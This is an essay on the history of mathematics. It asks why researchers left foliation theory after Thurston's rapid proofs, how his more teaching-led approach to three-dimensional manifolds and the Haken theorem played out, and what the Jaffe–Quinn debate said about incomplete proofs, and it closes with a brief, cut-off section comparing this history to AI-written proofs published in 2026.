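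These memories do support Thurston's complaint about the entry barrier. Much of Epstein's course went into trying to understand the proof for codimension greater than one. Poénaru remembers that several mathematicians tried to explain the codimension-one theorem to the group, and "always got bogged down before managing to get to the main point". The American topologist Bob Edwards finally succeeded in a series of lectures. Fathi learned one of Thurston's arguments about groups of diffeomorphisms from Haefliger, in a private conversation at a 1976 summer school in Varenna. Thurston had taught one of the courses there but never delivered the manuscript of his lectures. Experts at the centre of the subject needed lectures and private conversations to learn these proofs, so a student working alone from the papers had little chance of understanding them.

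Still, hard proofs alone did not drive the Orsay group out of foliations. Poénaru places Edwards's lectures before the group's turn to hyperbolic geometry, so they had already overcome the entry barrier when they left. The subject they turned to was no easier. In the autumn of 1976, Poénaru brought in notes on Thurston's new theory of surfaces, with definitions, pictures and statements of results but no full proofs. He, Fathi and Laudenbach ran a seminar in 1976–77 to fill in the details. They were stuck on one step until Thurston gave them the right hint in half an hour at Plans-sur-Bex in 1978. Their book came out the following year. The main difference from foliations was that the proofs still had to be written, so whoever wrote them would have something to publish. This fits Thurston's remarks about theorem credit better than his remarks about the entry barrier.

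### Strasbourg and Lille

At Strasbourg, where the subject began, Reeb and Godbillon continued to supervise theses on foliations. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos list Edmond Fedida's in 1973, Bobo Seke's in 1977 and Slaheddine Chihi's in 1979. All three are about foliations with extra geometric structure in the directions across the leaves, a topic that began independently of Thurston. His new examples of such structures later drew many more people to it.

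Vlad Sergiescu joined Gilbert Hector's seminar at Lille in 1976, the year Thurston's codimension-one theorem appeared. The participants wanted to know what the Godbillon–Vey invariant measures, a question Dennis Sullivan had asked in a course at Orsay in 1973. One approach was to find which foliations have invariant zero. Rosenberg and Thurston had already asked this about foliations without holonomy, meaning that if you walk around any loop in a leaf, the neighbouring leaves come back to where they started. The Lille group studied a broader class, the foliations with no resilient leaves, which are leaves that spiral in on themselves. Gérard Duminy proved that the invariant vanishes for all of these.

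Duminy's proof split the invariant into two factors, which let people use methods from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over long times. Steven Hurder and Anatole Katok later proved that the invariant stays the same under some changes of coordinates that are not smooth. No one yet knows whether it stays the same under every continuous change.

Sergiescu never met Thurston. He and his colleagues could do this work because they had a good question, met weekly with a roomful of people who cared about it, and did not need the long existence proofs to get started.

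### Other reasons to leave

The field may have lost people for reasons that Thurston did not consider or that he mentioned only to reject. These reasons lead to different predictions than his own two explanations do.

| Explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| The main questions were settled | Little important work on foliations afterwards |
| Fashion changed | People move to subjects that already have prestige |
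| Jobs were scarce | Neighbouring subjects lose students at a similar rate |
| Thurston's new subject drew people away | People start leaving in about 1976, for surfaces and three-dimensional manifolds |
| The proofs were too hard to learn | People who had a good teacher stay, and others go |
| Thurston took most of the credit | People leave the areas where he solved the big problems and stay in areas where he did not |

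Academic jobs in mathematics were scarce in the United States in the 1970s. This would have made students more likely to heed a warning, but it does not explain why they would avoid foliations in particular. In France, people who wrote theses on surfaces and three-dimensional manifolds at Orsay and in Paris in the 1980s did find positions, partly because the country was spreading its mathematics posts more widely. Aberdein and Ashton (2023), in *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice*, describe interviews in which Morten Misfeldt and Mikkel Willum Johansen asked research mathematicians how they choose problems and found that funding mattered little. But those interviews date from the 2010s, and a graduate student in 1975 had more reason to worry about money than an established researcher does.

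Fashion explains more, since foliation theory was in fashion when Thurston arrived. Sergiescu remembers "a big excitement" around 1970, when Bott's theorem, Haefliger's classifying spaces and the Godbillon–Vey invariant were all new. A field that popular will probably shrink somewhat, whatever anyone proves. But hyperbolic geometry was not an obvious next fashion. Poénaru recalls that many people looked down on it and that a distinguished colleague called it just "a gadget". Jean Dieudonné did not mention it in his broad surveys of modern mathematics. The people who moved to it were following Thurston and a few others, against the general taste.

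The dates at Orsay fit very well with the idea that Thurston's new work drew people away from foliations. The foliation course ran in about 1976, and the surface seminar began that autumn. Sergiescu dates Thurston's move to three-dimensional manifolds to 1976–77. In Thurston's account, however, other people had started to leave before he did. If American students left early because of the warnings and the Orsay group left later because they had found something better, both accounts could be right, and Thurston would be a cause in both places.

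Thurston also worked on contact geometry, but French mathematicians did not abandon that field. A contact structure is the opposite of a foliation, because its little tiles twist at every point and so never join up into surfaces. In 1971, Robert Lutz and Jean Martinet, who worked at Strasbourg, proved that every closed orientable three-dimensional manifold has one. Four years later, Thurston and Horst Elmar Winkelnkemper published a proof less than a page long. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos nevertheless describe contact geometry as still extremely active in France, "in contrast with the theory of foliations". This suggests that people did not leave foliation theory simply because Thurston was faster. In contact geometry, he had found a short proof of a result already credited to others, and the harder question of which higher-dimensional manifolds have contact structures was still open. In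 foliation theory, he had answered the general existence questions himself.

Sergeraert recalls that Mather had difficulty publishing his codimension-one result on groups of diffeomorphisms, which finally appeared in 1975. Thurston had been explaining the general version, in every dimension, to people at Princeton since 1973. Mather's name is still on the theorem, but a less established mathematician might have decided it was safer to work on something else.

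Yearly counts would test this better than memories can. Mathematical Reviews, which indexes the literature, gives each paper a subject code, and foliations have their own. If Thurston's account is right, the number of doctoral theses on foliations should have fallen before 1976, and by more than in neighbouring parts of topology, where graduates faced the same job market. The counts would have to start well before 1970 to avoid mistaking the end of a boom for a collapse. They would also have to separate countries, because what happened at Princeton may not have happened at Lille.

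The hardest decision would be what to count as foliation theory. Thurston's work on surfaces relies on measured foliations, which divide a surface into curves, except at a few singular points, and come with a way to measure distance across the curves. Levitt had left the subject as it stood in 1974, but he spent years on measured foliations, and a search for papers with "foliation" in the title would still include his. If such papers count, some of the people who seemed to leave had only moved to another part of the subject.

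Laudenbach and Papadopoulos mention ten reports given on Thurston's work at the Séminaire Bourbaki, a Paris seminar where speakers present other people's recent results. Five date from 1976 to 1980. The first two of these are about foliations, and the other three are about surfaces and hyperbolic geometry. Of the five later reports, only Étienne Ghys's is about the kind of foliation theory that people were working on in 1974. This very small sample shows where interest in Thurston had gone, but not how many people were still working on foliations.

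### Was it finished?

The AMS wrote in a notice of Thurston's death that foliation theory "seemed to be finished", since he had settled most of its big questions. This is a fair description of the problems people had in mind in 1970. Ohshika and Papadopoulos write that within five years he had obtained all the general existence results anyone had hoped for. But Thurston did not think the subject was finished. In the 1976 paper that supposedly ended it, he wrote that "the theory of analytic foliations still has many unanswered questions". His 1994 claim that good questions remained was therefore not a defense he came up with later.

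The next twenty years of work on three-dimensional manifolds support him. Every closed three-dimensional manifold has a foliation by surfaces if you can fill holes with Reeb's doughnuts, so knowing that a foliation exists doesn't help you identify the manifold, but knowing that one exists without the doughnuts tells you a lot. Thurston worked this out with what mathematicians now call the Thurston norm. You can often cut and rejoin a surface inside a manifold to get a simpler one in the same homology class, which roughly means that it wraps around the manifold in the same way. The norm uses the Euler characteristic to measure how simple the surface can get.

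Thurston proved that if a foliation has no Reeb doughnuts, its closed leaves are as simple as possible. David Gabai, his former doctoral student, proved a converse in the early 1980s: under suitable conditions, a surface that is as simple as possible is a leaf of a foliation without Reeb doughnuts. So you can prove that no simpler surface exists by building such a foliation with your surface as a leaf. Gabai's paper also settled several of Thurston's conjectures. The 1970 list of open problems included none of these questions because nobody had thought to ask them.

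Thurston himself came back to foliations in the 1990s. With Yakov Eliashberg he studied confoliations, which are plane fields that fit together into leaves in some parts of a manifold and twist like a contact structure in others. Their work connected foliations and contact structures, which had looked like opposites. They proved that you can turn any twice-differentiable foliation of a three-dimensional manifold by surfaces, except the foliation of a circle times a 2-sphere by spheres, into a contact structure by tilting its planes as little as you like.

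In a 1997 preprint, Thurston studied taut foliations, those for which some closed curve crosses every leaf. He showed that a taut foliation on a suitable manifold turns each loop in the manifold into a rearrangement of the points of a circle, without losing any information. Danny Calegari and Nathan Dunfield later gave a new proof that made his ideas more precise, and extended the result to other kinds of foliation. Calegari had also been Thurston's student. People who could learn from Thurston in person did so much of this work that it was probably not a coincidence. Doctoral students often continue their adviser's research, but the same pattern would be expected if the papers alone were too hard to learn from.

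Other mathematicians took decades to find new proofs of the 1970s theorems. Eliashberg and Nikolai Mishachev published one for codimension greater than one in 1998, twenty-four years after Thurston's. Gaël Meigniez published a more elementary proof for codimension one in 2009, thirty-three years after the original. In a busy field, somebody usually simplifies an important proof much sooner, if only to teach it. The delay may also be partly because mathematicians get less credit for a second proof than for a first.

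Meigniez also proved, as Thurston had not, that every closed connected manifold of dimension four or more whose Euler characteristic is zero has a smooth codimension-one foliation in which every leaf passes arbitrarily close to every point. Such a foliation has no closed leaf. Novikov's theorem of 1965 rules this out on the 3-sphere, so it was natural to ask whether something similar is true in higher dimensions. Meigniez's examples show that it is not. According to Laudenbach and Papadopoulos, he got there by going back to Thurston's ideas, so a livelier field might have found the answer decades earlier, though nobody can be sure, because a problem can look easy once it has been solved.

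Work on the original subject also continues. Kitano, Mitsumatsu and Morita's 2026 paper is about real-analytic lifts of Thurston's foliations, fifty years after he pointed out how much remained to be done on the analytic side. This suggests that Thurston had finished one list of questions, and that people who left because they thought he had finished the whole subject were wrong to do so.

### Who would be listening?

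Mathematicians usually explain their choice of problems by how beautiful or worthwhile the problems are. The philosopher Zoe Ashton has used the foliation story to support a different account. In *Mathematical problem choice and the contact of minds* (2018), she argued that mathematicians also need some assurance that they can reach the audience they want. She took the phrase "contact of minds" from the argumentation theorists Chaim Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca, who did not think the idea applied to mathematics. Contact requires the speaker to care about the audience and be open to question, and the audience to be willing to be persuaded and share a language with the speaker.

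Misfeldt and Johansen's interviews give this some support. The mathematicians they spoke to chose problems that interested them and that they thought they could solve, but they also wanted to know that other mathematicians would be interested. Aberdein and Ashton similarly read Thurston's story as showing that a field keeps its mathematicians only while it has a healthy community.

This helps to explain how a field could empty so quickly. Suppose a student proves a new theorem about foliations in 1975. Few people know enough of the language to follow it, and some of those who do are already moving to other subjects. Each departure shrinks the audience and gives the next person another reason to leave. A fairly small push could then start a large exodus, so we can infer little about the cause from the exodus's size. The warnings Thurston heard about may have mattered mainly because people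 repeated them. Even someone who did not believe that Thurston was cleaning out the field had to consider that others believed it.

Ashton's account is hard to tell apart from fashion, since both predict that people gather where other people are. They differ about small groups, because a dozen of the right people in Lille can be an audience but would not attract someone who follows the crowd. The survival of groups at Lille and Strasbourg counts in her favour, as does the work of Thurston's students, who could always talk to him and to each other. In the autumn of 1978, Levitt, who was 23 and by his own account had not yet proved a real theorem, visited Princeton and talked at length with Thurston about foliations on surfaces. He kept the notepad that Thurston had covered with drawings.

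### How much can one famous witness tell us?

Thurston's essay has become a standard source on what mathematicians do and want. In *As Thurston Says?*, Hanna and Larvor counted over 900 citations of its four printings on Google Scholar. They object to how other writers use the essay, especially in work on school teaching. They argue that one mathematician's opinion is poor evidence about mathematics in general, because mathematicians disagree more than outsiders expect.

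They cite two studies in which mathematicians disagreed about short proofs. Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein asked 112 mathematicians to rate how well twenty adjectives described a proof from a book of famously elegant ones. The answers fell into three quite different groups, and most of the mathematicians rated the proof below the midpoint for beauty. In the other study, 109 mathematicians judged whether a short calculus proof was valid; 29 said it was and 80 said it was not. Given such disagreement, it is risky to let one mathematician speak for all the others about what they want from their work.

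Hanna and Larvor also point out that Thurston was defending himself against Jaffe and Quinn. They add that his argument, by its own logic, applies only to pioneering research that others are not yet able to judge. Thurston warned readers not to assume that mathematicians everywhere have the same theory and practice of proof.

This criticism weakens some of Thurston's statements about foliations more than others. He heard for himself people say that he was killing the field, and Hanna and Larvor accept that quotations have a place in history and biography if writers handle them with care. The evidence for the break-up of the Orsay group does not depend on his word. His explanation of why people left is weaker, because he was describing other people's reasons, and the French recollections suggest that he underestimated how much his own next subject attracted them. Thurston asked people in the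 field whether Jaffe and Quinn's paragraph about his work matched what they had seen, but that paragraph was about three-dimensional manifolds, so their answers do not support his account of foliations.

The criticism most weakens Thurston's general claims that mathematicians want understanding more than answers and that they go where they can earn credit. Foliation theory in the 1970s is only one case, and an unusual one, because the subject was very young and Thurston worked exceptionally fast. It can show that many correct theorems, proved quickly, may help to empty a field, but not how often this happens. Finding that out would require studying other fields where somebody answered the main questions very quickly, including those where everybody stayed.

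## What did he do differently with three-dimensional manifolds, and what did it cost?

Thurston took a different approach to his next subject, three-dimensional manifolds. He put most of his effort into teaching people how he pictured these spaces, was slow to publish proofs, and left many results for others to find. The subject thrived, but other mathematicians took about twenty years to publish a complete proof of his main theorem. In the meantime, Jaffe and Quinn publicly accused him of delaying other people's work.

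### Eight geometries

Every closed two-sided surface can be given a geometry that is the same at every point. A sphere is round. A torus can be flat, like a video-game screen where you leave on the right and come back on the left. A surface with two or more holes is hyperbolic. You can make the two-holed surface from an octagon by gluing its edges in pairs, which brings all eight corners together at a single point. For the surface to be smooth there, the corners must add up to 360 degrees, but those of a flat regular octagon measure 135 degrees each, for a total of 1,080. In the hyperbolic plane, the angles of a regular octagon get smaller as the octagon grows, and at one size each is 45 degrees, so the eight corners fit together exactly.

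The same method works one dimension up. Gluing each face of a dodecahedron, a solid with twelve pentagonal faces, to the opposite one after a turn that lines up the pentagons gives a manifold whose geometry depends on the turn. If the turn is a tenth of a full circle, the edges come together in threes, so the angle between neighbouring faces has to be 120 degrees. An ordinary dodecahedron has an angle of about 117 degrees, but a slightly swollen one in the round geometry of the 3-sphere has the required angle. If the turn is three tenths, the edges come together in fives and the angle has to be 72 degrees, which only a dodecahedron in hyperbolic space can have.

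Some three-dimensional manifolds have no single geometry. Thurston's geometrization conjecture says that you can cut every closed one into pieces that each carry one of eight geometries. You first cut along spheres, plugging the holes with balls, until every remaining sphere encloses a ball. Then you cut along tori. The eight geometries are the round, the flat, the hyperbolic, two that combine a line with a sphere or a hyperbolic plane, and three that have a twist built in. The Poincaré conjecture of 1904 says that the 3-sphere is the only closed three-dimensional manifold in which every loop shrinks to a point. It is a special case of Thurston's conjecture, because only the round geometry fits such a manifold.

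The hyperbolic pieces are the most varied and the most useful. George Mostow proved that a closed three-dimensional manifold has at most one hyperbolic geometry, so any quantity measured in that geometry, such as volume, is determined by the manifold's topology. Two hyperbolic manifolds with different volumes must therefore be topologically different.

Two or three years after he made the conjecture, Thurston proved it for Haken manifolds, which you can cut into balls, step by step, along incompressible surfaces. A surface is incompressible if a loop on it can shrink to a point in the manifold only when it can already do so on the surface. In the main case of the theorem, a closed Haken manifold is hyperbolic if it contains no incompressible torus. *Thurston's Bounded image theorem* (2022) also gives a version for manifolds whose boundary consists of tori. Removing a thin tube around a knot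 leaves such a manifold, and this version shows that it is hyperbolic unless the knot belongs to one of two well-understood families.

### Cutting and regluing

The proof begins by cutting the manifold along incompressible surfaces. Wolfgang Haken had shown that repeating this eventually leaves only balls, and a ball easily carries a hyperbolic geometry. Thurston then undid the cuts in reverse order, showing at each stage that if the pieces were hyperbolic, he could glue them together into something hyperbolic.

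The hard part is making the pieces fit. A piece with a boundary surface has many hyperbolic geometries, one for each shape the surface can take. The space of these shapes is called Teichmüller space, and for a surface with two holes it takes six numbers to specify a shape. Suppose you want to glue a piece M to a piece N along such a surface. Choosing a shape X for the boundary of M fixes the geometry of M, which determines a second shape for the same surface, roughly its shape as seen from inside M. Thurston's skinning map, σ_M, takes the outer shape X to the inner shape σ_M(X).

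If the boundary of N has outer shape Y, then *Skinning maps* gives the condition for gluing. The inner shape on each side must match the outer shape on the other. Once you label the points of the two surfaces so that they correspond, this says

σ_M(X) = Y and σ_N(Y) = X.

Putting one equation into the other gives σ_N(σ_M(X)) = X. So Thurston had to find a fixed point, a shape that the combined map leaves unchanged. *Windows, cores and skinning maps* (2016) explains that a fixed point turns a gluing that made sense only for stretchable surfaces into one that respects the geometry. Much of the problem about three-dimensional spaces thus becomes a problem about a map from a space of surface shapes to itself.

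One way to look for a fixed point is to start with any shape and apply the map again and again. The map brings shapes closer together, but that alone does not guarantee a fixed point. The function f(x) = x + 1/x also brings any two numbers above 1 closer together, yet it has no fixed point. Starting from 1, it gives 2, then 2.5, then 2.9, and the values grow without limit. Thurston needed to rule this out for his shapes, and his bounded image theorem was meant to do so. In the simplest case, when no essential cylinder runs through the piece from boundary to boundary, the theorem states that every output of the skinning map lies in one bounded part of Teichmüller space. According to *Skinning maps are finite-to-one* (2012), his original approach was to extend the map to a larger, compact space of hyperbolic structures, so that the shapes could not go off to infinity.

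Curtis McMullen later found another way, which *Combination Theorems in Groups, Geometry and Dynamics* (2021) describes. He studied the derivative of the skinning map, which measures how strongly the map shrinks very small changes of shape. If each round shrinks every change to at most nine tenths of its size, for example, then twenty rounds shrink it to at most about an eighth, and the shapes must settle down.

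None of this works for manifolds that fibre over a circle. You build one by thickening a surface into a slab and gluing the top to the bottom after some rearrangement φ of the surface. Cutting the manifold open gives back the slab, with one face opposite the other, so the matching condition requires a shape that φ leaves unchanged. But in the hyperbolic case φ stretches the surface along one family of curves and squeezes it along another, so no shape stays the same. Thurston instead gave the two faces different shapes, pushed them further and further apart by repeatedly applying φ at one end and its inverse at the other, and proved that the geometries in between approach a limit with the symmetry he needed.

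In *Hyperbolic Structures on 3-manifolds, II*, Thurston credits Troels Jørgensen with the first examples of hyperbolic manifolds of this type. He adds that before he met Jørgensen he had tried to find even a negatively curved geometry on one, and that this attempt led him to study rearrangements of surfaces closely. So the theory of surfaces that drew the Orsay group away from foliations began as a by-product of his work on this problem.

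### Notes in the post

Hardly anyone was ready for such a proof. Thurston recalled that it went against thirty years of trends in topology, and that topologists needed time to understand what the conjecture meant and what it was good for. He counted ten mathematical theories that the work drew on, including foliations and discrete subgroups of Lie groups.

From 1978 to 1980 he taught a graduate course on the subject at Princeton and wrote notes for it. In a preface quoted in *Some footnotes on Thurston's Notes "The Geometry and Topology of 3-manifolds"* (2024), Steve Kerckhoff remembers that Thurston began writing them himself and after a while enlisted Bill Floyd and Kerckhoff to help. John Milnor supplied the part on computing volumes. The chapter numbers run up to 13, but there is no chapter 10 or 12.

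Thurston gave copies of the notes to a few people, and soon others wrote from around the world to ask for them. The mailing list grew to about 1,200 names, and an instalment went out every couple of months. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos write that people in France who had been following his work saw at once how important the notes were.

Thurston had tried to put his real thoughts into the notes, and readers ran many seminars to study them. Participants usually said that the notes were inspiring and beautiful, but that they had just spent three weeks working out the details of one section and would have liked more explanation. *Some footnotes* describes the notes as using only elementary mathematics and requiring almost no prior knowledge, but taking time, visualisation and imagination. A student could therefore start reading them without the half a dozen specialised theories she had needed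 for the foliation papers, though she could still get stuck later.

This method moved work from the author to the readers, who had to repeat it many times. If twelve seminars each spent three weeks on the same passage, they used thirty-six weeks of meetings to recover something Thurston might have been able to write out in a few days. Some of that time was well spent, because people who rebuild an argument for themselves tend to understand it. But readers also wanted an easier route. In 1987 Richard Canary, David Epstein (who had taught the foliation course at Orsay) and Paul Green published a long commentary called "Notes on notes of Thurston".

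### Two minutes or an hour

In the summer of 1980, the American Mathematical Society held a workshop at Bowdoin College in Maine for topologists, people who worked on dynamical systems, and specialists in Kleinian groups, which are groups of rigid motions of hyperbolic space. Thurston found that he could explain some parts of the proof to the topologists in two minutes, while the analysts needed an hour's lecture before they began to follow. For other parts, the reverse was true. Many parts that should have taken two minutes took at least an hour for everyone, because nobody there had the background.

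Thurston does not say which parts each group found easy. Presumably the topologists quickly saw how to cut a manifold along incompressible surfaces, and the analysts were already familiar with Teichmüller space.

Suppose the proof had ten steps, four of them easy for topologists, four easy for analysts and two easy for neither, and that an easy step took two minutes to explain and a hard one took an hour. Someone who shared all of Thurston's background could have heard the whole proof in twenty minutes. Topologists would have needed a little over six hours, because six of the steps would have been hard for them. With both groups in the room, the explanation would have taken ten hours, because every step would have been hard for someone. The time needed to explain the same proof depends on how much the listeners already know.

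Thurston used the term "expansion factor" for how much longer an idea becomes when you explain it to someone who lacks background in the subject. He thought his own factor was unusually large because he had learned much of his mathematics alone and had built private mental models for it. He could learn other people's models easily enough, but they could not learn his unless he taught them.

The expansion factor can therefore fall without any change to the proof. Once the topologists at Bowdoin had learned some Teichmüller theory, every later lecture that used it would be shorter for them. All the work of writing out one proof in full for people without the background goes toward a single theorem. Thurston put infrastructure first for this reason, although he also says that he was reacting to what had happened with foliations and to "social pressures", which he does not specify.

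Thurston also explained the details of his proofs to the few people who wanted them. He wrote papers containing the substantive parts of his proof for Haken manifolds, but they drew almost no response. He was slow to state or publish many other theorems he knew how to prove, which he says left room for others to gain credit. He believed he had avoided the two worst outcomes. One was keeping the discovery to himself, perhaps in the hope of proving the Poincaré conjecture. The other was presenting an unassailable theory that was hard to learn and had nobody to keep it alive.

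### "A roadblock rather than an inspiration"

Jaffe and Quinn thought that Thurston had caused a third kind of trouble. Their cautionary tales include three sentences on the Haken theorem, which they called a grand insight delivered with beautiful but insufficient hints. They said that the proof had never been fully published and that for many investigators the claim became "a roadblock rather than an inspiration".

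Jaffe and Quinn had two objections to incomplete proofs. The first was that other people cannot tell which parts are safe to build on, so they must either check everything themselves or stay away. The second was that nobody gets credit twice for the same result, so "filling in the details of a theorem by X" sounds like a chore compared with the achievement of "verifying a conjecture of X." The missing work therefore tends to arrive late, from people who developed the methods for some other problem where they could claim the credit. For this reason, Jaffe and Quinn wanted mathematicians who published incomplete proofs to share the credit with whoever finished them.

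Thurston answered that he had proved the theorem, not guessed it. By this he meant that he had a clear and complete flow of ideas, including details, that had withstood a great deal of scrutiny from himself and others. Mathematicians had quickly accepted the proof and were quoting and using it, and nobody in the field had challenged it or asked him for details that were not available. He granted that people sometimes need a validated result just to cite it, but he thought published accounts by him and others had given them one.

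Thurston openly acknowledged that people had believed him so soon because of the available documentation, their experience of him, and the opinions of experts to whom he had spent a lot of time explaining the proof. This was probably good enough for somebody at Princeton, but a mathematician in a small department far away could not ask Thurston or anyone who had talked to him, and so had to take the theorem on trust or not use it.

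The *Bulletin of the American Mathematical Society* also published replies from fifteen other people. Most were more interested in physics than in Thurston, and several disliked being told how to behave. Atiyah, in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"*, agreed that authors should distinguish proofs from heuristic arguments, but found the article's tone too authoritarian. He cited William Hodge, whose proof of his theory of harmonic forms was faulty. Better analysts later supplied correct proofs, and Hodge's reputation did not suffer.

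Armand Borel's reply was more damaging to Thurston because Borel rejected most of what Jaffe and Quinn proposed. He still believed that no part of mathematics can flourish for long without solid foundations and proofs. The lack of them had hurt the Italian school of algebraic geometry, and he felt that it was probably hurting Thurston's programme too. He wrote that mathematicians had corrected all the lapses he mentioned except Thurston's. He gave no example of the harm to Thurston's programme, so it is hard to know how much of it he had seen and how much he inferred.

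Jeremy Gray, a historian of mathematics, pointed out that people who work away from the main centres do not know how much the experts privately doubt a claim. René Thom took the strictest position, that it is unethical to use a result whose proof you do not understand. By that rule, many people who cited the Haken theorem in the 1980s acted unethically, as has almost everyone who has cited a long paper. Thurston says he learned as a graduate student that mathematicians need not have read everything in their own bibliographies.

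Two of the other replies contain suggestions that happen to fit this case. Albert Schwarz wanted a range of labels for unfinished work, including one for an author who has detailed proofs and does not plan to write them up, but will help anybody willing to do so. That label describes what Thurston did much better than "conjecture" would have. Morris Hirsch, Thurston's old supervisor, proposed, at least partly in fun, that theorems should carry a date, like wine. After ten years without anyone finding an error, people could generally accept the result, but after thirty years without an independent proof, they should start to believe it less.

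In *Response to Comments on "Theoretical Mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn called Thurston's essay extremely thoughtful and accepted a good deal of it. They agreed that papers are a poor way to meet a subject for the first time. But they thought he was describing the understanding that a teacher hopes to give students, which is enough for appreciating a result but usually not for extending it, because that requires the details. In their view, a mathematician of his power might manage with conversations, but he should be careful about assuming that others could. They also broadened Gray's point about distance to include distance in time, since later generations have only what somebody wrote down.

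Both sides cited Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Thurston had written that experts came to believe it on the strength of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. The details were still in doubt when Jaffe and Quinn wrote their rejoinder in December 1993, and they took this as proof that written documents come first. Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired the argument the following year. The experts had been right to trust the ideas, but it had also been right to wait, because the gap took more than a year of work to get round.

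### What reached print

Thurston planned a series of papers on the Haken theorem, but only the first appeared in a journal. John Morgan wrote a long outline of the proof, and Jean-Pierre Otal and Michael Kapovich later wrote their own full accounts.

| Year | What became available |
|---|---|
| 1978–80 | Thurston's course notes, by post |
| 1982 | The geometrization conjecture in print, with a list of 24 questions |
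| 1984 | Morgan's outline of the Haken proof |
| 1986 | Thurston's first paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*; two more as preprints |
| 1990 | McMullen's new proof that the fixed point exists |
| 1996 | Otal's proof for manifolds that fibre over a circle |
| 1998 | Otal's proof for the others; Thurston's two preprints go online |
| 2001 | Kapovich's book on the manifolds that do not fibre |
| 2003 | Perelman's proof of the full conjecture |
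| 2022 | A complete proof of the general bounded image theorem; the course notes as a printed volume |

Jaffe and Quinn had the facts right in 1993, when a reader who wanted the whole proof had to assemble it from an outline, one journal paper, some preprints and McMullen's article. They were less right about the consequences, because people did fill the gap with new proofs that carry their own names. Those people also stood to learn more than Thurston had proved. *Skinning maps* points out that a sufficiently explicit proof of the fixed-point theorem could give information about the geometry itself, while Thurston's theorem establishes only that the geometry exists. The Haken theorem would also have passed Hirsch's test, since independent proofs arrived well within thirty years.

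The bounded image theorem, which Thurston had used to show that the shapes stay within bounds, fared worse. According to *Thurston's broken windows only theorem revisited* (2023), some of those who wrote up the proof mentioned the theorem and noted that they did not know how to prove it. They proved a weaker statement, the bounded orbit theorem, which says that the shapes stay within bounds if you start from one and keep applying the map. That is enough for the Haken theorem, so the results that depend on the Haken theorem were never in doubt. A full proof of the simplest case, without cylinders, was in print by 2012. For the general case, *Thurston's Bounded image theorem* reports that nobody had a complete proof until 2022, some forty years after Thurston's lectures and ten years after his death. The 2023 paper offers only a guess at how he had planned to prove it.

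This is close to what Jaffe and Quinn had warned about, though it concerns one step rather than a whole field. Thurston seems to have half expected it. In *Hyperbolic Structures on 3-manifolds, II*, he describes his first proof of the theorem about fibred manifolds as "unwritten, soon-to-be-forgotten", and thanks Dennis Sullivan for persistently attacking it.

Grigori Perelman proved the full conjecture by a different method, using the Ricci flow that Richard Hamilton had introduced. The flow gradually changes the geometry of a manifold, shrinking regions with positive curvature and expanding those with negative curvature. It can break down, for instance where a thin neck pinches off. Perelman showed how to cut the manifold there, cap the ends and continue the flow until the geometric pieces appear. Thurston had written in 1994 that extending his own proof was unlikely to work, and that a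 general proof would probably make the special cases obsolete. He was right on the first point and nearly right on the second, since one later version of Perelman's last step still uses the Haken theorem.

Perelman's preprints were also terse, and he gave no details for one of the results he relied on. Several groups wrote out complete versions, and the checking was essentially finished by 2006, three years later, compared with about twenty years for the Haken proof. The million-dollar prize for the Poincaré conjecture no doubt motivated people, but Perelman also had readers who already knew the Ricci flow, whereas Thurston had to train his own.

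### Can two subjects settle it?

Thurston's career is only weak evidence that teaching a way of thinking draws people into a field, because far more than the teaching changed between his two subjects. Mathematicians left foliations after he quickly published hard proofs there, while others took up three-dimensional manifolds, where he taught his way of thinking.

The biggest difference was in how much remained to be done. By 1976 he had settled the general existence questions about foliations. In 1982 he gave topologists 24 questions to work on and a conjecture that included the Poincaré conjecture, the most famous problem in their subject. That would probably have attracted ambitious students whatever the notes were like. If he had proved all of geometrization in 1980, they might have stayed away despite the notes. He was also better known by then, and 1,200 people asked for his lecture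 notes, which he could not have counted on when he had just finished his doctorate.

Thurston also made at least two deliberate changes. He explained more and published fewer proofs, and either could account for the result. His theory of surfaces offers a partial check, because there he published fewer proofs without explaining much more. The Orsay group filled in his outline almost entirely by themselves, and Laudenbach and Papadopoulos note that he never attended the group's seminar. This suggests that leaving proofs to others can work even without much teaching, if they are experts who enjoy each other's company.

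The responses to different parts of his work on three-dimensional manifolds make a better comparison. Thurston says that many people absorbed the concepts he had spent his time explaining, that few worked through the harder sections of his notes until much later, and that the papers containing the proofs met with near silence. The author, readers and years were the same, so fame and fashion cannot explain the difference. Difficulty can explain part of it, since harder material takes longer to absorb however well somebody explains it. But the proof papers were written for people who wanted those proofs, and the lack of response supports his view that most readers wanted something else.

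The field's history after 2003 also counts in Thurston's favour. Perelman had answered its main question, as Thurston had once done for foliations, but this time people did not leave. In 2004 Ian Agol, and independently Danny Calegari and David Gabai, proved Albert Marden's 1974 conjecture about the shape of infinite hyperbolic manifolds. In 2012 Agol announced a proof that every closed hyperbolic three-dimensional manifold has a finite covering that is Haken. A field whose ideas are widely understood can apparently find new problems after its central one is solved. But many of Thurston's 24 questions were also still open, so this history does not isolate the effect of his teaching. The teaching probably helped people learn the subject, while the open problems probably did more to attract them.

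### What he regretted

Thurston wrote that he had not published as much as he should have, and that the Haken theorem was only one of several projects he had delivered badly or not at all. While he concentrated on the background, the subject moved on and he became somewhat disengaged from it. He also wrote that he had not done enough to promote the field or the careers of the excellent people in it. He excused this last failing a little, because he thought that to hand a line of research over to students, you have to let go of it and stop yourself from thinking about it very hard.

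Lack of time was part of the trouble. Success had brought Thurston offers of extra work, and he tended to say yes. He directed a research institute in Berkeley, helped make the film *Not Knot* about knots and hyperbolic space, and spent years turning his notes into a book that would explain things properly. The volume published in 1997 expands the first three chapters of those notes.

He valued this work as much as proving theorems, and still did in 2010. That year, someone asked on MathOverflow, a question-and-answer site for mathematicians, what an ordinary person could contribute to mathematics. Thurston replied that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, not theorems by themselves.

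Thurston knew that his choices had earned him less credit than he could have had, and he said that he was in a position not to need more. By the time his approach had begun to show results, he held a chair at Princeton and a Fields Medal. A mathematician looking for a first permanent job could hardly have held back theorems so that other people could prove them.

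## Do the same effects appear in the AI proofs of 2026?

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI twice published AI-written solutions to problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. It released a proof for one very famous problem on 8 September and 722 papers on the evening of 6 October. Specialists found the September proof almost unreadable, and several people whose problems were solved in October said this had ended their research plans. Both complaints resemble Thurston's account of foliations. But mathematicians in the 1970s could question Thurston in person and move to subjects he had not worked on.

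### A fluid that starts at rest

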